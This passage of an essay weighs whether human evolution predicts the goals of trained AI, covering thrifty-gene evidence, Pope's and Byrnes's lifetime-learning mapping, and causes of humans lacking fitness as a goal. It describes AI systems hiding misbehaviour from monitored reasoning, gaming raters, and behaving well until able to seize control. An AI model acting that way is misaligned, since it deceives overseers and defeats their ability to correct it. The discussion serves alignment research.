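Drift and selection should leave different traces in DNA. When selection spreads a gene version quickly, it usually carries a long stretch of neighbouring DNA with it. Wang and Speakman looked for this and similar signs in 115 variants linked to BMI. Wu and Xu report that nine variants showed signs of selection, and that selection had favoured leanness in five of them. *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* adds that in three of the four cases where selection favoured fat, the signals came from more than 30,000 years ago, well before farming. Speakman and Elmquist, who count the cases slightly differently, say that randomly chosen variants show as many signs of selection.

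The best candidate for a thrifty gene came from a 2020 study of a region of DNA that selection clearly favoured in Europeans. One variant there is associated with body fat and affects a molecule that regulates metabolism in mice. Wu and Xu treat it as solid support for Neel's hypothesis. I am less sure, because the same region contains the gene that lets adults digest milk. Selection for digesting milk could have carried the fat-related variant along with it.

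Ancient DNA has since provided a more direct test. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, traced changes in gene frequencies in Europe and western Asia. They used DNA from nearly 16,000 ancient people and over 6,000 modern ones, and a method for separating steady selection from migration and chance (Broad Institute, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*). An earlier version of the study, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise*, reports that a genetic score for body fat fell by around one standard deviation in 10,000 years.

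This earlier version calls the fall consistent with the thrifty gene hypothesis. PsyPost's *Ancient DNA maps how natural selection shaped European traits over 10,000 years*, a report on the published paper, says the same fall challenges the hypothesis. Stewart-Williams, in *Recent human evolution in Europe*, takes the first view and suggests that farming reduced the need to carry fat. These conflicting interpretations illustrate Gould and Lewontin's criticism of adaptive explanations. The disagreement is possible because "thrifty gene" now covers more than one hypothesis, and these make different predictions.

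| Explanation of fat-related genes | Expected change since farming began | Does the fall in the score fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Famines among farmers favoured storing fat | Rise | No |
| Scarcity before farming favoured storing fat, and farming relieved it | Fall | Yes |
| The upper limit lapsed long ago and its genes drift | No steady direction | No |

The result counts against Prentice's version of the thrifty gene hypothesis, at least in this part of the world. It also fits poorly with Speakman's drift explanation, because drift should not push hundreds of variants in the same direction. Both conclusions are tentative, because the score comes from people living today and the same variants may have had different effects in ancient people. Selection may also have acted on a different trait that the variants influence. Another proposal is that obesity is a by-product of adaptation to climate,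 since people whose ancestors lived in the cold may burn more fat to keep warm. Wu and Xu conclude that each explanation could be partly true.

### What the analogy loses if an explanation is false

The fact that people do not aim at fitness does not depend on any of these explanations. Even if selection had nothing to do with the taste for ice cream, people would still not be eating it to spread their genes. Likewise, most men's lack of interest in donating sperm is evidence about what they want, however they came to want it.

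Evolutionary explanations matter when a writer uses the human case to predict which proxies an AI system will acquire. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent is unlikely to produce kindness by the route they describe, because an AI does not start with a human-like brain that it could use to imagine how people feel. This argument depends on their guess about how kindness evolved. If kindness evolved because it attracted allies, training that rewards an AI for cooperating might reproduce part of the cause. If it evolved from parental care, the cause is again missing from AI training. Their broader point, that human kindness has a particular history which AI systems do not share, holds under all of these explanations, but it does not establish whether other histories can lead to kindness.

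The two accounts of obesity also suggest different lessons for AI developers, so citing obesity simply as a case of evolution going wrong does not specify which problem to expect. On Neel's account, selection built a system that worked well in the past but does harm in new conditions, which would suggest training AI systems in a wider range of situations. On Speakman's account, a safeguard decayed because selection stopped maintaining it, which would suggest continuing to test for good behaviour after a system has learned it.

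Critics of adaptationism neither clearly support nor clearly oppose the evolution analogy. If many human desires are by-products or results of chance, then selection often fails to produce what it favours, and training may produce strange results in AI systems too. If the love of music is a by-product, as some psychologists believe, then people devote their lives to something that selection never favoured for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this kind of outcome from AI training.

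But the same criticism weakens the first premise, that selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive fitness. If a desire arose by chance, selection was hardly acting on it, so it is not an example of strong optimisation missing its target. According to SciTechDaily, the ancient-DNA researchers estimate that steady selection in one direction explains only about 2 per cent of the genetic changes they observed. Many of the other changes may have had no effect on behaviour, so this figure does not measure how much of human nature arose by chance. Given this estimate, though, advocates of the analogy cannot assume that a trait was strongly selected just because it exists.

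The best human example for the analogy is therefore a desire that selection must have acted on strongly, such as the sex drive. Hardly anything affects reproduction more directly. Selection shaped the sex drive in our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, yet it still does not include a wish for offspring. Kindness and obesity are much weaker examples, because biologists do not yet know how much selection favoured either.

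## Which part of evolution corresponds to AI training?

Natural selection changed the human genome over many generations, while experience and reward change each person's brain over one lifetime. Either process could correspond to AI training. The third premise of the evolution analogy is that AI training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters. Several critics think training corresponds to within-lifetime learning instead. If they are right, people's lack of interest in fitness is mostly evidence about something other than training.

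### Two mappings

Training an agent to play Pac-Man involves two algorithms. One chooses moves based on what is on the screen. The other, usually some form of gradient descent, edits the first so that it plays better. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) describes how human evolution seems to fit this pattern, with the brain as the algorithm that chooses actions and natural selection as the one that edits it. We will call this the evolution mapping.

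Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for lessons about AI safety, thinks the fit is poor. Natural selection changes the genome, and a brain built from that genome then learns for decades. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he compares the genome to the code that a developer writes to train the Pac-Man agent. In this comparison, which we call the lifetime mapping, learning over a lifetime corresponds to the training run. The brain's reward circuitry, the mostly inborn machinery that reinforces some behaviours and discourages others, corresponds to the training objective.

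| In humans | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers choosing the network's design and reward |
| Genome | The model's parameters | The training code |
| Learning in one lifetime | What the model learns while in use | Gradient descent |
| Gap to examine | Between fitness and a person's values | Between reward circuitry and a person's values |

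The lifetime mapping better matches what changes. Gradient descent adjusts the same parameters that produce a model's decisions, whereas a mutation affects a person's decisions only through a brain that still has to grow and learn. *The evolution argument sucks* similarly argues that evolution produces a type of organism, while a training run produces an individual AI. On this view, the human case suggests that developers could not instil a goal merely by choosing a network's architecture and training settings, but nobody is trying to instil goals that way.

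Some defenders of the analogy call this a nitpick, since selection still produced creatures that do not want what they were selected for. That is a fair answer if the conclusion is only that a gap between what is selected for and what is wanted is possible. Anyone who wants to estimate how likely or how large the gap will be in AI has to decide which human gap to look at.

### When selection follows a gradient

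The evolution mapping has some mathematics on its side. In a simple model, natural selection and gradient descent are nearly the same process.

Suppose a parent's genome is a single number, θ, and the parent has two offspring. One is an exact copy. The other has a small mutation δ, which is equally likely to be upward or downward. Only one of them survives to become the next parent, and the mutant's chance of surviving is one-half plus k times its advantage in fitness. For a small mutation, that advantage is the slope of fitness at θ multiplied by δ. The average change in θ per generation is then

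average of [δ × (1/2 + k × slope × δ)] = k × slope × (average of δ²).

The one-half drops out because upward and downward mutations cancel. The remaining term is proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent, except that selection increases fitness while gradient descent reduces loss.

For example, suppose each mutation changes θ by +0.1 or −0.1, the slope is 0.2 and k = 1. An upward mutant survives 52 per cent of the time and a downward one 48 per cent, so θ rises by an average of 0.002 per generation. In any one generation, though, θ either moves up or down by 0.1 or stays the same, so selection follows the slope only when averaged over many generations.

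The derivation assumes that:

- the fitness of each genome stays fixed;
- the genome has a constant length and varies continuously;
- mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction;
- the population is a single parent with two offspring;
- parents do not mix their genes.

The population can be larger if each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. Another version allows recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, but it requires that genes mix throughout the population and that fitness not depend on which variants are common. Real organisms break these assumptions, because DNA changes in discrete steps and an animal's fitness often depends on what its neighbours do, as it did for the cooperators and defectors. Populations also split into separate species, which has no counterpart in the training of one network.

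In 2021 the physicist Stephen Whitelam and colleagues proved a similar result for artificial neural networks. Their procedure changes a network's parameters at random, then keeps or rejects the change according to its effect on the loss. As the changes become very small, this becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent without the noise. In their simulations, the two methods matched closely even with changes of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

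The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank went further in 2025. He used the Price equation to write natural selection and a wide range of learning algorithms in one form:

change in parameters = M × slope + bias + noise.

M determines how far the parameters move in each direction for a given slope. In natural selection, M is the variation in the population, because selection cannot favour a variant that nobody has. In the simplest form of gradient descent, M is the learning rate. The bias term covers effects such as momentum, which is the tendency of some training methods to keep moving in the direction of earlier steps.

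These results support the evolution mapping less than they first appear to. The theorems describe how a process changes whatever the mutations act on. Whitelam and colleagues mutated the network's own parameters, but biological mutations alter genomes. Selection could therefore follow the fitness gradient perfectly and still be a search for good reward circuits and learning rules, as it is under the lifetime mapping. Frank's equation covers so many algorithms that it cannot explain why one would produce a faithful learned goal and another would not.

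Two training runs with the same update rule can produce different goals. The CoinRun agents learned to run to the right-hand end of each level because the coin was always there. If the developers had put the coin in different places, agents trained by the same gradient descent would have earned less reward for running to the end and more for finding the coin. The learned goal depends on the data, the reward and the network's design as well as the update rule.

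### The gap between rewards and values

Quintin Pope is the best-known advocate of the comparison with lifetime learning. Filan (2023), who interviewed him, describes him as a leading researcher in shard theory, an approach to AI alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope argues that human learning and reward circuitry are better evidence than evolution about how an optimisation criterion produces values. He reasons that selection influenced a person's goals only by influencing how that person learns and what their brain finds rewarding, so once we know those two things and the person's surroundings, we can learn nothing more about their goals from the history of selection.

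Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's model of the brain, which fits this argument. In this model, a learning subsystem begins rather like an untrained neural network and improves with experience. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the rewards that shape the goals that the learning subsystem develops.

On this picture, the human failure to pursue fitness combines two failures. First, selection built reward circuits that respond to sweetness, pain and company, but none that responds to fitness. This resembles developers choosing a training objective that captures their intention badly. Second, people's values don't exactly match their reward circuits, which resembles a learned goal differing from its training objective.

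A person who loves diet cola has learned to pursue exactly what the tongue's sweetness detector reinforces, though that detector is a poor measure of nutrition. If AI training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, then sucralose is an example of a badly chosen objective, and it offers little support for Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of a strange inner preference.

Drugs are a better example of values that depart from reward. Most people who have never tried cocaine do not want to, even though they know it would strongly stimulate their reward circuitry. Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, summarises this as "reward is not the optimisation target". Reinforcement strengthens whatever a person did before the reward arrived, so somebody who has never taken cocaine has no reinforced habit of taking it. People who try it often come to want it badly. Values seem to follow the rewards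 a person has received more closely than the rewards they could obtain.

For AI, this predicts an outcome between faithful pursuit of the training objective and complete indifference to it. A system would come to care about things that were present when training rewarded it, and might or might not care about the reward itself. The gap between its goals and the training objective would be much smaller than the gap between human values and inclusive fitness.

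Making an AI system's desires match its reward function more closely does not always make it safer. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers systems that satisfy the letter of a reward function while defeating its purpose. If this happens because training makes their desires match the reward function too closely, developers might stop updating the desires at some point, but as his title suggests, stopping too early is also dangerous.

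Some readers doubt that human learning is a reassuring model. In a discussion headed *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, one of them worries that a second run of human evolution and learning could produce people who behave much as we do but whose values, pursued to the limit, would be terrible by our standards. The reply is that Pope wants to understand how rewards produce particular values, so that developers can choose rewards that produce the values they want, rather than copy the process and hope for the best.

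The comparison with human learning also has limits. The genome specifies some brain circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat. People also choose many of their own experiences, whereas developers choose most of a model's training data. The comparison's great advantage is that each person is a separate run of the learning process, although people are too similar to count as billions of independent cases.

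### Pope's reply to the sharp left turn

Soares forecast a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's good behaviour fails to keep up with its abilities. He based this forecast largely on human evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities grew explosively but attributes the growth to an inefficiency peculiar to evolution.

When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned disappears. Pope supposes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, in which evolution makes one small adjustment to the species' genes. Humans began to pass on some of what they learned through culture. If only one ten-thousandth of what one generation learned survived into the next, culture would still accumulate information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

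AI developers do not waste learning on this scale, so Pope sees no comparable untapped source of progress. They put most of their computation into one large training run instead of starting millions of small ones and deleting the results. *A lens on the sharp left turn* summarises his view by comparing current training to a single continuous lifetime. To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the process that designed it, and then leave it alone. Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but the explosions are not evidence about the risks of other manufacturers' designs.

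He makes a related argument about goals. Prehistoric foragers and modern city-dwellers are separate training runs on different data, because each group's brains learned in its own surroundings. Writers often treat them instead as a single system that evolution trained on the African savannah and then deployed in cities, where its behaviour went wrong. But even learners who picked up exactly what was rewarded would behave differently depending on which surroundings they learned in.

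This is a good reason not to treat ice cream as a case of a trained system misbehaving in a new environment. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people do not aim at fitness, because foragers did not aim at fitness either.

Pope accepts that AI progress could be fast, since AIs might speed it up by contributing to AI research or gathering their own training data. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study as it happens. Some of what he wrote about training practice is out of date. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and one later commenter suggests that this comes close to meeting his three conditions. The match is only partial, because developers still score the results and use the scores to change the model.

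### Objections to Pope

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that we would surely be less worried about AI if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop gradually and people had consciously devoted themselves to their genetic fitness. He concludes that what really happened should therefore make us more worried.

Pope argues that the human sharp left turn is little evidence that powerful optimisers in general tend to produce them, because he believes the loss of learning at death made it almost certain either way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this general tendency exists. If humans were certain to undergo a sharp left turn with the tendency, and had only a 10 per cent chance without it, the human case would raise the 50 per cent to 91. If a human sharp left turn was almost certain either way, the figure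 stays at about 50. Pope regards Mowshowitz's alternative history as close to impossible.

Mowshowitz agrees that if the human outcome was bound to happen, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms behind it, but he does not agree that it was. He also objects that an AI could go wrong without meeting Pope's three conditions, since a learner does not need a billionfold advantage to escape control. Pope replies that he was listing what it would take to repeat evolution's particular mechanism, not every way for AI to go wrong. This makes his conclusion much narrower. If his argument works, it removes only one of the reasons to expect a sharp left turn.

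The two also disagree about whether the lifetime mapping is comforting. Mowshowitz points out that it makes a system's values depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems. Pope finds the objection baffling, because he does not see where else a system's values could come from. They can both be right. If the lifetime mapping holds, developers have more control than evolution had, but that doesn't mean they will use it well.

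A different reply disputes Pope's biology. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes. For example, young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In monkeys, about 10 per cent of the neurons in certain brain regions respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another do so, which suggests a substantial capacity for imitation. If passing on learned information was so valuable, and animals could already do it, it is odd that they didn't evolve to make more use of it much sooner. Perhaps what changed was that ideas began to spread and compete in their own right, starting a second evolutionary process that led to the use of fire and to trade. We would then understand the rapid growth in human capabilities too poorly to rule out something similar in AI.

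One reader answers that animals' imitation and dams do not improve from one generation to the next as human knowledge does. Pope's argument can still hold if the claim is that other animals fail to build on what they inherit, rather than that they inherit nothing. But the cause of the human explosion remains uncertain, and we would need to know it to support Pope's strongest claim, that there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI progress.

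### A designer called Ev

The lifetime mapping compares researchers to evolution, since they choose the network's design and its reward. Pope rejects this half of the mapping as evidence because researchers' reasons for adopting a training method have almost nothing in common with the causes that drive selection. Byrnes tries to keep what is useful in it with a thought experiment.

He imagines an intelligent but not all-knowing demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. She includes pain so that they learn to avoid injury, and a reward for sweetness so that they learn to eat energy-rich food. She tests her design in Africa as it is then, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are playing video games indoors and planning their lives by astrology.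 Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, or hormones to prevent pregnancy.

In Byrnes's analogy, Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, human learning stands for the AI's training, and Ev's long absence stands for a period in which AIs act and invent things without detailed human approval. Ev's humans changed their own surroundings by inventing new things, so her tests could not include the situations that mattered most. Byrnes concludes that programmers who choose every drive with care may still be surprised by the goals their systems develop. Pope claims that the explosion in human capabilities was a one-off, and Byrnes answers that he expects another 100,000 years would surprise Ev even more.

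The story adds no new evidence, because Ev's results are human history, but it does remove the objection that evolution was not a designer. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky contrasted evolution with a human engineer, who would have directly made fitness the goal of a newly invented planning mind. Developers of neural networks cannot yet reliably set a goal directly, so in this respect they are in Ev's position.

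It is harder to show that Ev would be disappointed than that she would be surprised. Byrnes notes that we could give her many different ultimate aims, all consistent with the humans she built. If future people replaced their DNA with another molecule, she might be delighted or appalled, depending on which aim we chose. The thought experiment therefore gives more support to the claim that learned goals are hard to predict than to the claim that they will be bad.

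One objection is that many of Ev's surprises look predictable, so a cleverer designer might have avoided them. Byrnes hopes this is right, but suspects that they look predictable mainly in hindsight. He takes more seriously a second objection, that real developers have tools Ev did not use, such as inspecting a system's internal workings and correcting it while it operates. He thinks tests before release help less, because a system that keeps learning will reach ideas and options that nobody tested. Ev's experience is a closer guide to AIs that work unsupervised for long stretches than to systems that developers inspect and retrain every few months.

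## Why humans lack fitness as a goal, and whether the cause recurs in training

Human evolution is evidence about the goals of trained AI systems only if whatever kept fitness out of human goals also operates in training. Biologists, economists and writers on AI have proposed at least six causes, and several could be true together. Some explain only why people have few children, not why they never aimed to have many descendants.

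### Nobody had the concept of fitness

Selection can strengthen a desire only if some organisms already have it to some degree, and none of our distant ancestors had the concept of inclusive fitness. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, an essay on training AI systems with human feedback, compares desires to knobs on the genome, where selection could not turn up the desire for genetic fitness because it had no knob. A language model, by contrast, has learned a good deal about kindness and honesty from text before developers start rewarding it for either.

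The essay also proposes that training might strengthen a representation the model already has, because reinforcement strengthens whatever inside the model produced the rewarded answer. If developers prompt the model to write as a kind person and then reward its answers, they may strengthen its existing representation of kindness. But a clever model might produce the same answers by calculating what the raters want, and then the reward would strengthen that calculation instead. The essay therefore recommends training this way early, while the model is too weak to make that calculation.

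One reader replied that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the total with their neighbours'. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have served fitness very well without requiring a theory of genetics, yet selection did not make it anyone's dominant desire. The reader finds the thought of two grandchildren a little nicer than the thought of none, but finds a hundred worse, and says that a love of books influences an ordinary day far more.

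The essay's author answered that having the concept is only one of several conditions. People must also act on the desire, their plans must succeed, and genes must be able to make the desire stronger or weaker. A desire for grandchildren may have failed to meet one of these conditions. The author accepted that, on this reading, the theory fits the evidence but does not necessarily explain it better than rival theories do. This is a large concession, because if our ancestors had a concept that would have done nearly as well as fitness, the lack of a fitness concept is probably not the main reason people lack the goal.

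Having a concept also doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* gives the encouraging example of models trained to help distressed users, which can recognise a delusion and gently question it. But it points out that a pretrained model could memorise a document describing how it should behave and still play a hostile character. Training might also strengthen a close substitute for kindness, such as writing text that users would rate as kind. A language model that understands its own training also has the concept of a high score, so developers could strengthen that concept instead of kindness.

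### The genome is too small and too indirect

Human DNA has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the genome comes to about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. Selection also shapes brain circuits only indirectly, through genes that bias how they form, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly.

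Genes can attach a reward to something that reaches the senses directly, such as sweetness, much more easily than to an idea. A child forms the concept of a grandchild years after conception, in brain circuits whose details depend on experience, and the genes would have to link a reward to those circuits. Size alone cannot be the obstacle, since Hamilton's rule fits on one line and the genome has room for the instructions for an eye. Developers have less trouble attaching rewards to concepts because they can keep adjusting a network after it has formed them.

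Yudkowsky and Soares grant the difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they think it makes matters worse. Our ancestors did better if they looked honest and friendly. The genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, and people needed to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Genes that made people care about honesty were a simple way to make them look honest. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns in a model, so there is less need for the model to care about honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even evolution usually finds other solutions, as with lions, which routinely kill the cubs of other lions.

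This argument fits poorly with the evolution analogy. A person who keeps a promise when they could safely have broken it and had more descendants has failed to maximise fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares value that failure and fear that gradient descent will not repeat it. They expect an AI's behaviour to match its training objective more closely than human behaviour matches fitness, at least in situations like those in training, and they expect trouble because the objective rewards the appearance of honesty. They may well be right, but their worry is about objectives that capture the designers' intention badly. The worry also depends on how strongly training favours simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent has some bias towards them, and nobody has shown that honesty is harder for a large network to learn than a long list of situations in which dishonesty is rewarded.

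### Intermediate desires work better when information is poor

Economists have asked why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake, when only descendants count for selection. Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that people have too few children to learn from experience what helps children survive, which also helps with the puzzle about grandchildren. Suppose a mother raises three children on one food, which gives each a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and three on another, which gives each a 50 per cent chance. More children survive on the better food only 44 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the two foods tie or the worse one appears better. A mother with an inborn liking for the better food doesn't need to compare them herself, because that liking reflects what happened to thousands of earlier mothers.

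Robson compares this with the chess program Deep Blue, which could not calculate to the end of a game. It looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored each position by the remaining pieces and where they stood. Such scores can come from the study of many complete games, so a program that gives its queen a high value uses information it could not gather during one game.

#### Samuelson and Swinkels's model

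Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, worked out when a desire for an intermediate thing helps. In their model, an animal can eat some food or leave it. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it doesn't, with probability q. It receives a signal about each probability, such as the sight of a rival near the food, and turns the signals into estimates. Let δ be its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. Survival is worth 1 to the animal and the act of eating is worth y, so it eats if

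y + δ > 0.

An animal with y = 0 cares about nothing but success. This is the best design if p and q really are equal, on average, whenever the animal thinks they are. Otherwise, selection favours the value of y for which

average of (p − q), over the cases where δ = −y, is 0.

The liking for food should leave the animal undecided in just those cases where eating and not eating are equally good.

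In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it is noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. With y = 0, the animal eats whenever p is above the noise. When it is undecided, p averages 1/2, well above q, so the animal is too reluctant to eat. The best value of y is 1/3. The animal is then undecided when p is 1/3 below the noise, so p lies between 0 and 2/3 and averages 1/3, the same as q.

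The animal that cares only about success survives to reproduce 50 per cent of the time. The one that also likes eating does so 52.5 per cent of the time, and one that knew q would do so 55.6 per cent of the time. An advantage of this size is easily large enough for selection to act on.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it would be much harder for selection to improve the animal's beliefs instead. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the right amount of liking without any animal knowing why carrots are good. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. In their model, the animal must interpret all its signals by one rule, and no single rule suits every situation.

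In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the animal with a taste for food still values reproductive success, and they note that removing this value would be harmful. The model therefore explains why a creature that wants to reproduce should also love food, but not why most people do not care at all about their genetic success. To explain that, we also need something like Robson's small samples or the missing concept of fitness.

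#### Rayo and Becker's model

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005, final version 2007), Rayo and Becker ask what shape a reward should take. A forager chooses where to look for fruit. How much she finds depends on her choice and on luck, and her happiness depends on how much she finds. Rayo and Becker assume that happiness has a minimum and a maximum, because a brain is finite, and that she cannot tell two choices apart if she expects nearly equal happiness from them.

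Suppose a forager gathers 10 kilograms of fruit on average in the best place and 9 in the next best, and luck typically adds or removes about 2. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 kilograms, the two places differ by only 0.05 in expected happiness, and she may not notice. Now suppose her happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kilograms. She passes that mark about 60 per cent of the time in the better place and 40 per cent in the other, so expected happiness differs by about 0.2. Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump of this kind is the best possible reward in their model.

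The threshold at which happiness jumps has to move when circumstances change. In a rich valley where every place yields at least 20 kilograms, a forager with her threshold at 9.5 would be equally happy everywhere and would have no reason to choose the better places. Selection therefore favours a threshold that follows what she and her neighbours have recently achieved, which would explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others. Rayo and Becker assume that the rewards are for things like food, health and the welfare of kin, so their model explains why satisfaction fades but not why people lack fitness as a goal.

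#### Risks that relatives share

Poor information is one obstacle to aiming directly at fitness. Another is that the best choice for each individual can wipe out its family line. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an environment that rewards one action in 80 per cent of generations and another in the remaining 20 per cent, with the same action rewarded for everybody at once. An individual does best by always taking the action that is rewarded more often. But if everyone in a family line does this, the line dies out the first time the other action is rewarded. The line grows fastest if 80 per cent of its members take the first action and 20 per cent take the second, although members then succeed only 68 per cent of the time on average. Ordinary training of a single network has no close counterpart to this extinction.

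#### What the models predict for AI

The economists' models suggest that the gap between a system's goals and the score it is trained on should shrink as the system becomes better informed. Samuelson and Swinkels show that a creature with a full understanding of the world would do best by caring only about its descendants. Similarly, a weak AI system that cannot tell which steps lead to a high score should benefit from having steps that usually do, such as writing longer answers, as goals in themselves. A system that understands the task and the scoring needs such goals less. Training also provides far more feedback than a parent gets, since developers can score millions of responses. The cause is therefore only partly present in training, and it should matter most in long tasks that are scored at the end. A smaller gap helps only if the score measures what the developers want.

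### The environment changed faster than selection could respond

Even a gene with a clear advantage can take a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, to spread through a population. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, fewer than three generations ago. Selection has had no time to adapt human desires to the pill, and little time to adapt them to cities.

This explains why desires that once produced children now produce fewer, but not why people lack the goal of fitness, which foragers lacked too.

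Desires can conflict even when the environment has not changed. Samuelson and Swinkels consider a diner who prefers salad until a steak is sizzling nearby, then wishes he had never entered the restaurant. They think such temptation was useful in the past. A hunter's beliefs about the dangers of a particular hunt are fairly reliable, but his belief that food will stay plentiful is not, since famine can follow many good years. Selection should therefore favour a stronger push towards food in front of him than towards food he has to hunt. In one of their numerical examples, the best push towards an option in plain sight is three times as strong.

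AI systems meet situations that their training did not include. In *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope argues that, unlike evolution, developers can correct the unwanted behaviour that results. There was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so selection could not penalise a taste for it, but researchers who see a model doing something unwanted can penalise that and retrain the model in weeks. This helps with behaviour that appears gradually or in tests, but less with behaviour that first appears when a system has enough power to ignore its developers.

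### Culture supplies many human aims

People learn many of their aims from one another, such as winning at chess or entering a monastery. An idea can spread without helping its holders reproduce, because they can pass it on to pupils and strangers as well as to their own children. Priestly celibacy, for example, has lasted for centuries even though priests who keep the vow have no children to pass it on to.

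Other animals have much less culture than humans and do not aim at fitness either, so culture is probably not the basic reason humans lack fitness as a goal. But it can explain why human aims are so varied, and why some are so bad for fitness.

Something like this cause is clearly present in language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. If they take on aims from that writing, those aims will differ from the training objective of predicting the next word, but they may resemble human aims, including admirable ones. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this matters much, because a system need not become friendly to predict friendly people, just as it need not become drunk to predict drunk people. They are right about prediction, but their argument does not settle whether further training turns a predicted character into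 a lasting disposition.

Brennan and colleagues study how long such a disposition would last. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, and it learns by counting how often people reward each choice. Suppose people have rewarded obeying the rule 90 times and completing the task 10 times, so the agent obeys the rule 90 per cent of the time. If developers then reward only the task, obedience falls to 75 per cent after 20 rounds of training and to 50 per cent after 80. With ten times as much earlier experience, the fall to 50 per cent would take 800 rounds. An agent that forgets old experience changes faster.

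Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, which suggest that the training target and the retention of experience both matter. They do not claim to have shown that deployed language models work this way. They also warn that an environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as good conduct if it is badly designed. The order of training also matters for the evolution analogy, because culture influences people throughout their lives, while a language model's training may end with a long period on tasks alone.

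### Nobody was checking the result

No one was overseeing human evolution, so no one could adjust human desires when humans invented contraception. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dogs as a better comparison for AI training, because people decided which dogs would breed. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. The sight of a human face strongly raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. The breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly those that people bred for aggression.

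Developers have more control than breeders, because gradient descent can correct a fault without waiting for a lucky mutation. Parents cannot rewire the circuits that may make a child enjoy bullying, but developers can stop rewarding a behaviour in training. This control may still not be enough. In the essay's thought experiment, dogs bred to be vastly more intelligent than people might replace us with owners who play with them more.

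The larger difficulty is that developers mostly check what a system does, and as in CoinRun, different goals can produce the same behaviour. A breeder of humans who wanted people to value descendants might offer contraceptive pills to each generation and breed only from those who refused. After many generations nearly everyone would refuse, but perhaps only because they disliked swallowing pills. She would have corrected the failure she tested for, but a new contraceptive that wasn't a pill could bring it back.

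Correction can even make a fault harder to see. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

Samuelson and Swinkels's explanation of the fear of snakes suggests that correction is least useful when a mistake gives no warning before it kills. Suppose a swamp contains snakes whose bite is always fatal, and one crossing in a thousand ends in a bite. Someone who crosses a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance of dying, with no warning before the fatal bite. Now suppose a poisonous mushroom kills two in a thousand of the people who eat it and makes the others ill. It is deadlier per attempt, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns to stop. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that experience does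 not easily change, and let people learn about mushrooms by eating them. Developers are in a similar position. They can correct an AI that flatters users, because the flattery is visible and they can survive it, but they may have no chance to correct one that behaves well until it can take control.

One response is to train for corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the system or shut it down. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* expresses the hope that even an imperfect version would be stable, because a roughly corrigible system would refuse drastic steps, such as seizing resources, that might make its imperfections dangerous. A reader replied that corrigibility has close imitations too, and that many of them could lead to different outcomes as the system becomes more capable. Human evolution offers little evidence on this unresolved disagreement,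 because humans were never selected for accepting corrections from evolution.

### Which causes recur

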